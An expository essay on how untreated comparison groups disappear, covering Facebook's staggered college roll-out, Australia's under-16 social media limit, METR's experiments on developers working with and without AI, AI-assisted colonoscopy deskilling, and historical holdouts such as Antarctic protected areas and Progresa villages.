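Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used this staggered adoption to estimate Facebook's effect on students. They found the dates when Facebook opened to 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, which listed the colleges it had admitted. The association that runs a large student health survey then matched these dates with more than 430,000 responses from 2000 to 2008.

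The survey did not ask who used Facebook, so the economists counted every student at a college with access as treated. This is reasonable because about 85% of students at such colleges had a profile by September 2005. After Facebook arrived, students' scores on an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations relative to colleges where access had not changed. Braghieri and colleagues compare this to about 22% of the effect of losing a job on mental health, or to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%.

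The colleges that got Facebook first were larger and more selective, and their students had worse mental health to begin with. The economists therefore checked whether mental health at these colleges was already on a different trend, and confirmed the result with newer methods that avoid forbidden comparisons.

The first colleges got access to Facebook in the spring of 2004, and by the end of 2005 the vast majority had it, leaving few colleges for comparison. Because only three semesters separated the first group from the last, comparing colleges cannot show the effects of longer exposure. Braghieri and colleagues therefore also compared students at the same college who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time. This let them follow up to two and a half years of exposure, and the harm seemed, if anything, to grow.

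Two and a half years is still short compared with the seven years of social media that a child who joins at 11 has had by 18, and the students in the survey had grown up without it. Facebook was also a different product then. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the early site had no content feed or general photo sharing. Braghieri and colleagues give a similar warning and add that people may learn over time to protect themselves from the harm.

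The roll-out is more informative than a randomised experiment in one respect, because nearly all the students at the colleges joined and the estimate therefore includes the effect of friends' use. Experimenters have paid people to cut down on social media for one to twelve weeks, and found that their well-being improved. But the participants' friends stayed online, and quitting alone may feel very different from quitting with friends. The roll-out estimate does not cover a childhood in which schoolfriends, parents and clubs are all online. By the time many children grew up that way, there was no similar group offline to compare them with.

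### The disagreement over harm

The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook could explain about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades. They say this figure rests on relatively strong assumptions, and it extrapolates a short-run estimate to a period with no colleges without Facebook for comparison.

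Other researchers doubt that the effect is large. Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026) quotes the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, who sees a wide gap between public perception and the actual trends. A report by the American Academy of Pediatrics, described in Zon.it's *Divieto social agli under 16*, warns that studies vary in quality and suggests that adolescents who already have mental health problems suffer more. If so, an average effect close to zero could hide serious harm to a minority.

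The age at which children start may matter too. Zon.it describes an Italian study of more than 5,000 students in Lombardy. Students who had a profile from the first year of middle school were later more than six months of schooling behind those who joined after 14 in Italian, and almost a year behind in mathematics. Their English scores were no lower. Parents who allow an early profile may differ from other parents in many ways, so some of the gap probably comes from selection. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) reports new research suggesting that parents, schools and the age of first use may matter as much as restricting access to platforms.

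The Australian government relied partly on more direct evidence. In a survey of children aged 10 to 15 who used social media, 71% had come across harmful content, 52% had experienced cyberbullying and 24% had experienced online sexual harassment. Researchers don't need a comparison group to know that these things happened, but they do need one to find out how many of the same children would have been bullied offline instead, and whether their mental health would have been better without social media.

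### Australia's limit and its first results

Since 10 December 2025, platforms in Australia have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from having accounts. The regulator, eSafety, considers that the rule covers ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. According to VietnamPlus' *Nhiều nước đặt giới hạn tuổi sử dụng mạng xã hội*, companies risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. Social Media Today reports that platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by March 2026.

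That number overstates how much changed. eSafety surveyed families before the limit and again after three months. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share who used social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most children who had accounts before the limit had kept them or opened new ones, mainly because platforms failed to check ages effectively.

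Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports on a study led by the University of Newcastle in Australia, which followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 over the same three months. More than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. About two-thirds had encountered an age check, often just a question about their age. Teenagers over 16 served as a comparison group inside Australia because the limit did not apply to them. If the limit had worked, use should have been clearly lower just below 16 than just above, but the researchers found no convincing sign of such a difference.

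Teenagers have a good reason to ignore the limit if their friends do. In surveys reported in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), teenagers said they would comply only once two in three of their peers had, and they thought that those who complied were less popular. Compliance was low at first and fell to about 5% two months later.

So far the limit has hardly created a less exposed group. About 85% of the students joined Facebook, so the average rise of 0.085 standard deviations corresponds to about 0.1 for each user. If social media harms children as much as Facebook harmed the students, the fall in use of 4.4 percentage points in Australia would improve the average child's score by only about 0.0044 standard deviations. Researchers would need two groups of about 800,000 children each to have an 80% chance of detecting so small an improvement.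 If the limit had ended use altogether, about 2,100 in each group would be enough. Following the same children over time reduces these numbers, but not enough to make the smaller effect visible in an ordinary survey.

### What the official evaluation can detect

eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) sets out a two-year study of 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each paired with a parent. It has no comparison group of children without the limit, and eSafety rules out a randomised trial because the limit started everywhere in the country at once. It expects about half the participants to drop out at each wave, leaving between 450 and 560 pairs at the end. Phone tracking, which would be more reliable than children's own accounts of their use, was down to 127 participants by May 2026.

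eSafety plans to compare children who comply with children who don't, in place of an untreated group, which reintroduces selection bias. Children who comply may be less popular, as other teenagers believe, and unhappier for that reason, which would make the limit look harmful. They may also have stricter or more attentive parents and do better regardless of the limit, which would make it look helpful. eSafety acknowledges that it cannot fully rule out other explanations, and expects stronger evidence that the limit contributed to changes than that it caused them.

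The lag is an even greater difficulty. eSafety thinks that some outcomes may take five to ten years to emerge. The table shows how long children of different ages will have spent under the limit when the study's two years end, taking each child to have a birthday on the day it began:

| Age in December 2025 | Age in December 2027 | Years under the limit by then | Years under it by age 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
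| 16 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The participants who reach adulthood during the study will therefore have spent almost no time under the limit. Those who were 10 at the start will not turn 16 until December 2031, so researchers cannot see until then how they manage when they join social media.

Children who first join social media at 16 might be more mature and better able to ignore a cruel comment, or they might lack practice and suffer at 16 what others went through at 13. In the second case, the limit would have postponed the harm rather than prevented it. A survey of 14-year-olds would show good results in both cases.

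Secrecy is another harm that could grow slowly. The epidemiologist Amrit Kaur Purba warns that teenagers may move to places that are harder to monitor. In the official survey, among parents whose children used social media, the share who did not know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?*. A child who is breaking a rule may also be slower to ask for help, and a three-month survey could easily miss the consequences.

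The poor early results could also hide a delayed benefit. Many children who were 10 in 2025 had no account to give up, so they may find it easier to stay off social media than teenagers who already had one. If enough of them do, compliance in their year group could pass the two-in-three mark and become normal. After three months, the share of children who felt they were missing out by not having social media had already fallen from 43.3% to 36.3%. A government that judged the limit on its first two years might repeal it just before the benefit appeared.

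### Governments copied the limit before it had results

By early November 2026, more than 20 countries had adopted or were considering age limits or other controls on young people's social media use, according to VietnamPlus. According to Centrum.cz's *Polsko chce zakázat sociální sítě dětem do 15 let*, Poland's digital affairs minister met Australia's online safety commissioner in February 2026, and his ministry called the Australian experience a valuable guide for its own bill. Neither Australian study had yet reached its follow-up survey, so early success can't explain why other countries took up the policy.

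On 15 June, Britain announced its plan to protect children from harmful content, according to ABC News' *The UK is banning children's social media use* (2026). The Newcastle results came out ten days later. By then eSafety had reported major gaps in enforcement, but nobody had evidence that the limit improved children's mental health. When South Korea's president asked officials in November to study the idea, he pointed to policies in Europe, Australia and Canada. Ukraine's education minister gave a different reason, saying that Russian intelligence services recruit children through Telegram, according to Glavcom's *Діти і соцмережі*.

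Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, counted more than a dozen countries with plans to follow, according to the market research company Pureprofile. The details differ widely:

| Place | Minimum age | Position in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia | 16 | In force | VietnamPlus |
| Turkey, United Arab Emirates | 15 | In force | VietnamPlus |
| Greece | 15 | Parliament has passed a law | VietnamPlus |
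| Austria | 14 | Government has decided on a limit | VietnamPlus |
| New Zealand | 16 | Bill before parliament | Pureprofile |
| Poland | 15 | Government due to approve a bill in early 2027 | Centrum.cz |
| European Union | 13, with parental control until 15 | Commission proposed it on 17 September | Centrum.cz |
| Italy | 13, with a link to a parent's profile until 16 | Government amendment due by 18 November | Zon.it |
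| France | 15 | Constitutional Council rejected a ban on 14 August | Centrum.cz |

France's Constitutional Council found that a ban without an exception for parental consent interfered too much with freedom of communication. Australia's limit could still be struck down, as its highest court heard constitutional challenges in November, according to SBS. Ukraine's working group does not plan a full ban. Perrino (2026), in *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, finds that governments generally prefer rules on how companies design their services over Australian-style bans.

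### Which countries could still serve as a comparison

Before Australia introduced its age limit, the main question was how social media affects children, and researchers lacked a comparison group of children who did not use it. An effective limit creates such a group, but it also raises a second question about the effects of the limit itself. For that question, countries with a limit are the treated group, and countries where children can still join freely are the untreated group. Each new limit therefore adds evidence on the first question but removes a comparison country for the second.

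Some countries will still have no age limit for years to come. By the rule of thumb from the logistic curve, the last of them would adopt a limit before a five-year effect appeared only if half of all countries had done so by the middle of 2028, or by the end of 2030 for a ten-year effect. But the countries most like Australia are among the quickest to copy it. New Zealand would be a natural comparison, but its parliament is considering a bill modelled on the Australian law. Canada has also introduced a bill. The United States may remain without a limit for longer, but Internazionale reports that all fifty states have introduced measures to limit or regulate children's access, many of which have run into trouble in the courts.

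Rules on design also complicate the comparison. If one country bans accounts for under-16s and another removes personalised feeds and night-time notifications, children in both may become happier. Comparing the two countries would then show only which measure worked better, and if they worked about equally well, both might appear to have done nothing.

Even if every country adopts an age limit, comparing countries with different limits can still provide some evidence. A child in a country with a limit of 13 can use social media for three years before turning 16, when a child in Australia can start. Medicaid varied in a similar way among states that all had the programme, because the share of people eligible differed. The comparison will work only if enforcement is similar, since a well-enforced limit of 13 could keep more children off social media than a limit of 16 that most children evade.

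### Acting before proof, and learning from the order of adoption

iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the Australian government compares its limit to minimum drinking ages. The government's case for acting early is stronger than the poor first results suggest. Proof that takes ten years would come too late for children who are 8 today, because they will be adults by then. The makers of leaded petrol benefited for decades from a rule that let sales continue until somebody proved harm.

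But an age limit can do harm too, so the same caution applies to it. It restricts communication from the first day, and it may cut some children off from friends they can't easily meet in person. Louise Holly, a digital health researcher in Geneva, thinks measures such as better digital education might work better than a total ban. One argument for trying a limit is that a government can repeal it if it turns out badly, but this holds only if somebody can tell that it has.

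Australia could have introduced its age limit and still kept a comparison group for a time. It could have randomly split its six states and two mainland territories into two groups of four, starting the limit in one group in December 2025 and in the other two years later. Researchers could have compared the groups in the meantime. There are 70 ways to choose four from eight, so if the limit had no effect, the early four would have the four best results only one time in 70. Many children would still have had friends across a border, and some would have lied about where they lived. But randomizing whole states would suit this policy better than randomizing individual children, because teenagers comply only if most of their friends do.

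Detecting an effect that takes ten years to appear would require some states to delay the age limit for more than ten years. Few parents who believed in the limit would accept that for their children. A shorter delay would at least show whether the limit reduced use and whether it caused early distress.

Countries are already introducing age limits at different times, although no one has assigned the dates at random. Britain expects its limit to take effect in spring 2027, more than a year after Australia's. Researchers there will have good data from before it starts. Nation.Cymru's *Welsh study to test mental health impact of under-16s social media ban* describes a 2025 survey of more than 100,000 pupils in Wales, one in three of whom reported high levels of emotional problems. The Welsh study is part of a £9.3 million programme in which ten teams will work with more than 300,000 young people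 across the United Kingdom.

Britain may also enforce its limit more strictly. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom publishes assessment of age assurance methods*, the communications regulator Ofcom has identified four reliable ways to tell whether a user is 16, including photo ID matching and facial age estimation. If these checks keep most children off the platforms, Britain rather than Australia may produce the first large group of teenagers in a rich country to grow up with little social media.

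To use these differences, researchers would have to ask the same questions in several countries, including some with no plans for a limit, and start before the next countries adopt one. Luke Wolfenden, a co-author of the Newcastle study, called for timely and coordinated evaluation in an opinion piece listed by BMJ Group. The Welsh project will compare young people before and after the limit, so, as in the Australian evaluation, the limit's effects will be hard to separate from those of other changes in the same years. A matching survey in a country that does not change its rules would help.

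## AI tools at work: experiments that lost their unaided group

Programmers of any age can use AI, so researchers who want to see how they work without it have to find volunteers. Finding them became much harder during 2025. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran two similar experiments with software developers, one early in the year and one from August. By the second, a growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay.

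### Slower with AI, and convinced of the opposite

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first experiment, which ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

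The comparison group consisted of tasks, and every developer worked both with and without AI. People who choose AI may differ in other ways from people who don't, as the East Germans who went west differed from those who stayed, and this design avoided comparing the two. Developers listed their tasks before METR assigned each one to be done with or without AI, so they couldn't save the easiest ones for AI.

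Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Researchers could detect this error only because developers did some of the tasks without AI.

The result applies to a narrow setting. These developers knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code, a size the AI tools of the time handled poorly. Becker, Rush and colleagues also noted that people who relied heavily on AI might have been less willing to take part, but could not tell whether this affected the result.

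### The second experiment

In August 2025 METR began again with newer tools and a larger group. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first experiment. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Experiment | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
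| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

At face value, AI had gone from slowing the original developers down to speeding them up, but both newer intervals include no change. METR thought AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than before, but based this mainly on conversations with them. It called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement.

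The main reason was that the unaided work had started to disappear. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they were not submitting some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take 10 hours without AI. Eight are ordinary tasks on which AI saves half an hour, and two suit AI so well that they take only 2 hours with it:

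| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary tasks | 80 | 76 | −5% |
| Two tasks that suit AI | 20 | 4 | −80% |
| All ten | 100 | 80 | −20% |

If the developer withholds the two tasks that suit AI, the experiment will show a saving of 5%, a quarter of the true figure. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it makes the aided and unaided tasks comparable only among those that enter the experiment. Recruiting a thousand more developers who behave the same way would narrow the margin of error around 5% without bringing the estimate closer to 20%.

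Refusals to take part make the error larger. If a second developer has 100 hours of work, all of it suited to AI, the true saving for the two developers is 50%, since 200 hours become 100. If that developer declines to take part, the experiment still shows 5%.

Knowing how much work is missing would at least limit the possible error. Suppose AI cuts the time spent on the experiment's tasks by 4%, and developers have withheld a fifth of their work. The overall saving would be 3.2% if AI saves no time on the withheld work, and 23.2% if AI does that work instantly. With half the work withheld, the range is 2% to 52%. METR judged that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing developers were probably the heaviest users of AI, whom METR most wanted to study.

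### Lower pay and overlapping work

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. From its interviews and surveys, METR concluded that higher expectations of AI mattered more. But it changed the pay while the tools were improving, so the two experiments cannot show how many of the missing developers a higher rate would have kept.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks on which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of them. If developers give up on the hardest of these tasks, the ones they finish will make unaided work look quicker than it is, even if they submitted every task to the study.

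The time spent on a task also became harder to define. By late 2025 many developers were using AI agents, programs that carry out a task largely on their own. A developer might spend 20 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and do something else during the two hours in between. The developer could count that task as taking either 20 minutes or 2 hours and 20 minutes. METR considered this less serious than the missing tasks, but thought its timings were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

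### Other ways to measure the effect

METR proposed several alternatives. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work unaided. If researchers set the tasks, developers can't hold any back, but the tasks may not resemble the developers' usual work. Researchers could also assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. Developers would then hold back fewer tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part, because half would have to give up AI completely.

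METR's remaining proposals were to observe how developers use AI, send them questionnaires, and test how well AI agents complete tasks alone. None of these requires anyone to work without AI, so they are easier to carry out but have no comparison group.

METR first tried a questionnaire, surveying 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and company founders, between February and April 2026. METR (2026) reported in May that the typical respondent estimated AI had tripled their speed and multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. Speed can rise more than value because people may use AI for quick jobs that weren't worth doing before, such as building an attractive data display that their project barely needs.

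METR asked respondents how long equally valuable work would have taken them without AI, so they had to imagine the comparison group. METR had good reason to distrust their answers, since developers in its first experiment had misjudged the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that error, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

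The survey also suggests what it might cost to bring back an unaided group. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, which implies that someone earning $10,000 a month would need about $2,900 to go without it. METR regards these answers as weak evidence and would like to repeat the question with a real chance that respondents lose access for the month. It also expects experiments to become more expensive as unaided work takes longer relative to aided work. At $50 an hour, the task that takes 20 hours unaided would cost METR $1,000, compared with $100 with AI.

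*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes automatically collected records from 22,000 developers at companies that use the analytics firm Faros AI. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. These increases could be early signs of a delayed harm, but the companies may also have changed their staffing, products or deadlines in the same period.

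### Loss of unaided skill

A developer in METR's second experiment compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers who feel this way may still be fully able to work without AI. But if that ability fades, AI could do harm that nobody notices while the tools are working, and the unaided group would give misleading results even if it didn't shrink.

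Doctors who perform colonoscopies may provide an example. They look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and the adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Some clinics now use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen, and a review of 20 randomised trials found that it raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked what happened when these doctors worked without AI. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The study covered 19 doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience, and compared their unaided examinations in the three months before AI arrived with those in the three months after:

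| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less attentive without it. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so doctors may have missed mostly less dangerous growths.

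### Other explanations for the fall

This was a before-and-after comparison, and other things besides AI changed that winter. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

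*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and differences between patients as possible causes. Budzyń and colleagues still found the decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex. They also point out that the two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest declines, which may partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good autumn.

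A difference-in-differences analysis could have helped to settle this by comparing the study's centres with Polish centres that went through the same winter and suspension of screening without introducing AI. The study included no such centres. In a reply to letters about the study, the researchers called the work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

### Newer evidence from Norway and Japan

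In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after researchers took it away. They measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Neither group's unaided rate differed significantly between the periods before and after AI.

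The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their estimate for experienced doctors is also imprecise, and is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%.

The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Their last set of examinations came an average of 17 months after their first, and three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in that final phase. Every doctor went through the three phases in the same order, and no similar group worked without AI throughout to show how much these doctors would have improved anyway.

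In a three-year Japanese study, Okumura and colleagues saw no decline in unaided detection. But the same doctors examined some patients with AI and others without it. *Reply to Henry and East* says the unaided examinations may have benefited from what doctors had learned from AI. Exposure to AI could therefore raise or lower an unaided group's performance, and researchers can't tell which has happened if every doctor has used the tool.

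*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of early detection methods, calls the evidence on loss of skill inconsistent. The Polish result is a reason for further study but weak grounds for withdrawing AI from clinics.

### What switching AI off cannot show

A hospital can switch its AI off for a day and count what its doctors find. This shows how they would manage in a power cut or a cyber-attack, but not how they would have performed if AI had never arrived. In the Polish centres, AI seemed to add 2.9 percentage points to the detection rate when researchers compared days with and without it, but the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than in the months before AI arrived. Chance could explain either difference, but they point in opposite directions, and researchers could calculate the second only because they had records from before AI arrived.

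Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects randomised trials, because the doctors who examine patients without AI may already be used to working with it. If the full 6-point fall seen in Poland had also occurred in the unaided groups of the 20 trials, the gain of 8.1 points would shrink to about 2. There is no evidence that the fall was that large in those trials, but a trial that measures its doctors only after they have started using AI can't rule it out.

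In experiments with developers, too, a loss of unaided skill could look like an improvement in AI. Suppose a task takes 10 hours unaided and 9 with AI, a saving of 10%. If developers' unaided skills fade until the task takes 12 hours without AI but still takes 9 with it, the measured saving rises to 25% even though the AI is no better. This could in principle explain some of the improvement among METR's returning developers, though better tools are a more likely explanation.

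If everyone worked with AI, researchers could still test which of two AI tools worked better, but not how much either improved on skilled unaided work or whether AI had caused a rise in bugs or missed cancers. Records from before AI would help for a while, but they would become less useful as patients, software and equipment changed. A detection rate from 2021 would be a poor guide to what an unaided doctor could achieve with the instruments of 2040.

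New doctors may be affected more than experienced ones, because they could fail to learn a skill that their teachers learned but stopped practising. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which combines five trials with 3,158 patients, found that AI helped these doctors detect more adenomas. It names the effect on their later unaided work as the priority for research. A doctor who finished training at 33 in 2021 could work until about 2055, so researchers will have some doctors who learned without AI to compare with for decades. But those doctors will be older and more experienced than the ones who learned with AI, and eventually all of them will have used it too.

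In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that it isn't necessarily harmful if doctors practise one task less and focus on others. They recommend regular periods with the AI switched off, and separate checks of doctors' performance with and without it. This would help doctors stay able to work without AI, and the same precaution would make sense for officials if an AI governed their community. But the doctors would still use AI the rest of the time, so they would not be an untreated group. Keeping such a group would require some clinics to go without AI for years, and their patients might miss a real benefit. METR's second experiment suggests that researchers should recruit the group early, before people are so used to the tool that those still willing to work without it are no longer typical.

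## Untreated groups kept by rule: four precedents

Asking some clinics to go without AI for years would be unusual, but governments and drug companies have kept untreated groups on purpose before.

| Precedent | Held out | Who decided | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica | Small areas of land | The countries that run the Antarctic Treaty | No end date |
| American welfare experiments | Randomly chosen families | Federal government and states | Several years |
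| Mexico's Progresa | 186 villages | Mexican government | About eighteen months |
| Covid-19 vaccine trials | Volunteers on a placebo | Drug companies and regulators | Less than a year |

### Antarctica: land set aside for comparison

In 1966 the countries that govern Antarctica by treaty created their first fifteen specially protected areas. One of them, Moe Island, was to serve as a control area in case experiments on neighbouring Signy Island altered the ecosystem there. In 1972 the countries recommended keeping some places "inviolate" so that scientists could later compare them with places people had disturbed. Annex V of the treaty's environmental protocol, in force since 2002, has the same aim. Chignell, Liebeaux and colleagues (2026) trace this history in *Framing conservation in the Anthropocene*.

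They say only that the number of inviolate areas is small. Hughes (2026), in *The Antarctic Specially Managed Area (ASMA) spatial management tool*, counts 76 protected areas of all kinds, with a median size of 2.3 square kilometres. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that a meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026 added two more. Every protected area has a management plan, and visitors need a permit from a national authority.

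Permits have not kept people out of Antarctica's protected areas. *Area protection in Antarctica* (Hughes, Pertierra and Walton, 2013) found that areas protecting both habitat and research received three times as many visits as areas protecting habitat alone. Geologists on Deception Island accidentally trampled rare plants. In two protected areas near research stations on King George Island, people drove vehicles, disturbed wildlife and took fossils as souvenirs. Many areas have no routine monitoring, so damage elsewhere may have gone unnoticed.

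The protected areas are also in the wrong places for a fair comparison. *Antarctica's Protected Areas Are Inadequate, Unrepresentative, and at Risk* (Shaw, Terauds and colleagues, 2014) examines the 55 areas that protected life on ice-free land, where most Antarctic species live. These areas covered 1.5% of that land and were closer to tourist landings and research facilities than randomly chosen sites. The average estimated risk that a foreign species would establish itself was 12%, compared with 0.5% at random sites. Five of the continent's fifteen ecological regions had no such area.

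For research on microbes, a single visit can spoil a site. *Protection of Antarctic microbial communities* (Hughes, Cowan and Wilmotte, 2015) reports that a person sheds roughly 300 million skin cells a day, about a tenth of which may carry microbes. Records of past visits are incomplete, and a scientist who enters a site to check whether it is untouched will contaminate it. Hughes, Cowan and Wilmotte suggested closing some areas completely so that scientists could study them in 20, 50 or even 100 years with better instruments. Closure would keep those areas untreated by local visitors but not by airborne pollution, since industrial lead has already reached Antarctic ice.

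In 2023 Belgium tried to create two such areas, called Prohibited Zones, in the mountains of East Antarctica. One of them has no record of any human visit. Most countries' representatives supported the plan, but China objected that a ban on entry conflicts with freedom of scientific research. The treaty countries decide by consensus, so Belgium changed the zones to Restricted Zones, which people may enter with a permit. The countries then adopted the plan, and the UK government's *The Antarctic Treaty 45th Meeting 2023* (2023) lists the site as protected area No 179.

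The change of name affects who can end the holdout. Only the treaty countries together can open a Prohibited Zone, but a single government can issue a permit for a Restricted Zone. If each of the 29 countries with a vote had a one-in-a-thousand chance of issuing a permit each year, the zone would have a 23% chance of going fifty years without a permit being issued. Chignell and colleagues think the site is so remote that nobody is likely to test the rule.

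### American families kept under the old welfare rules

From 1962, American states could ask the federal government to waive parts of the law on Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), a cash benefit for poor families. Harvey, Camasso and Jagannathan note that every application had to include an evaluation plan. According to ASPE, a research office in the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the federal government had approved waivers for 43 states by August 1996. According to HHS testimony, almost all the waivers begun before the law changed that year included an experiment in which states randomly assigned some families to the new rules and others to a control group that stayed on the old ones.

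The states wanted freedom to change their rules, and the federal government granted it in return for a comparison group. The reforms were meant to move people off benefits and into jobs. People disagreed about whether this would leave poor families better off, so it was not clear that the control families were missing out.

This bargain ended in August 1996, when a new federal law replaced AFDC and gave states wide freedom to design their own welfare policies. States no longer needed waivers to change their rules, so the federal government lost its main way to get them to keep control groups. In a chapter of *Four Evaluations of Welfare Reform*, Howard Rolston argued that it was "highly desirable" to keep some of the groups formed before 1996. No other set of projects had an experimental design, and he thought researchers needed one to have a chance of understanding the law's effects.

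Some control groups did outlast the old law. HHS paid for additional research on children in five of the experiments, in Connecticut, Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Minnesota. Researchers interviewed families there between two and a half and six and a half years after random assignment. That was long enough to follow a toddler into the first years of school, but not into adulthood.

For the country as a whole, people had to argue from trends. The number of families on welfare fell sharply after 1996, which some people credited to the booming economy and others to the law's time limits and work requirements (Public Policy Institute of California, 2002). *Lessons from the 1996 welfare reform law approaching its 30th anniversary*, from AEI, a conservative think tank, credits the law with a surge in employment among never-married mothers. But the surge coincided with the boom, and every state came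 under the new law, leaving none for comparison, as in the example where communities A and D both adopted in year 1.

*Evaluating Welfare Reform in an Era of Transition* (National Research Council, 2001) explains that random assignment is highly credible because it makes two groups alike in all important ways except the policy. But control families in the welfare experiments lived among people under the new rules, and they might have heard about time limits, thought the limits applied to them, and looked for work sooner. Experiments that enrol families when they apply for benefits also miss anyone the new rules deter from applying. Keeping whole counties under the old rules would have captured that deterrent effect, but left far fewer units to compare.

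### Mexican villages that joined later

Mexico's Progresa, launched in 1997, paid poor families if their children attended school and the family went to health check-ups. The government randomly chose 320 villages to join early and 186 to join about eighteen months later, according to *Long-term impacts of the oportunidades conditional cash transfer program on rural youth*. Under this design, called phased entry, payments began in the spring of 1998 in the early villages and at the end of 1999 in the late ones.

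Progresa became a model for programmes in other countries, and in Mexico it reached more than 30 million people. By the time the first children were old enough to work, the late villages had been in the programme for years. *Do CCTs Improve Employment and Earnings in the Very Long-Term* (Kugler and Rojas, 2018) nevertheless used the original random assignment to follow children for up to 17 years. This comparison measures the effect of joining eighteen months earlier, which may be much smaller than the effect of the whole programme.

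Suppose each year in the programme raises a child's adult earnings by 1%. A child who spends nine years in it gains 9%, and a child of the same age in a late village, who spends seven and a half years in it, gains 7.5%. The gap of 1.5 percentage points is a sixth of the full effect, so researchers need about 36 times as many people to detect it as they would to detect the full effect.

The comparison is more useful if the programme matters most at a particular age. A baby born in an early village in spring 1998 was in the programme for her first eighteen months, while one born in a late village was not. If those months are decisive, the two may differ for life. Researchers who assessed children aged 8 to 10 in 2007 found somewhat fewer behavioural problems among those from the early villages than among those from the late ones.

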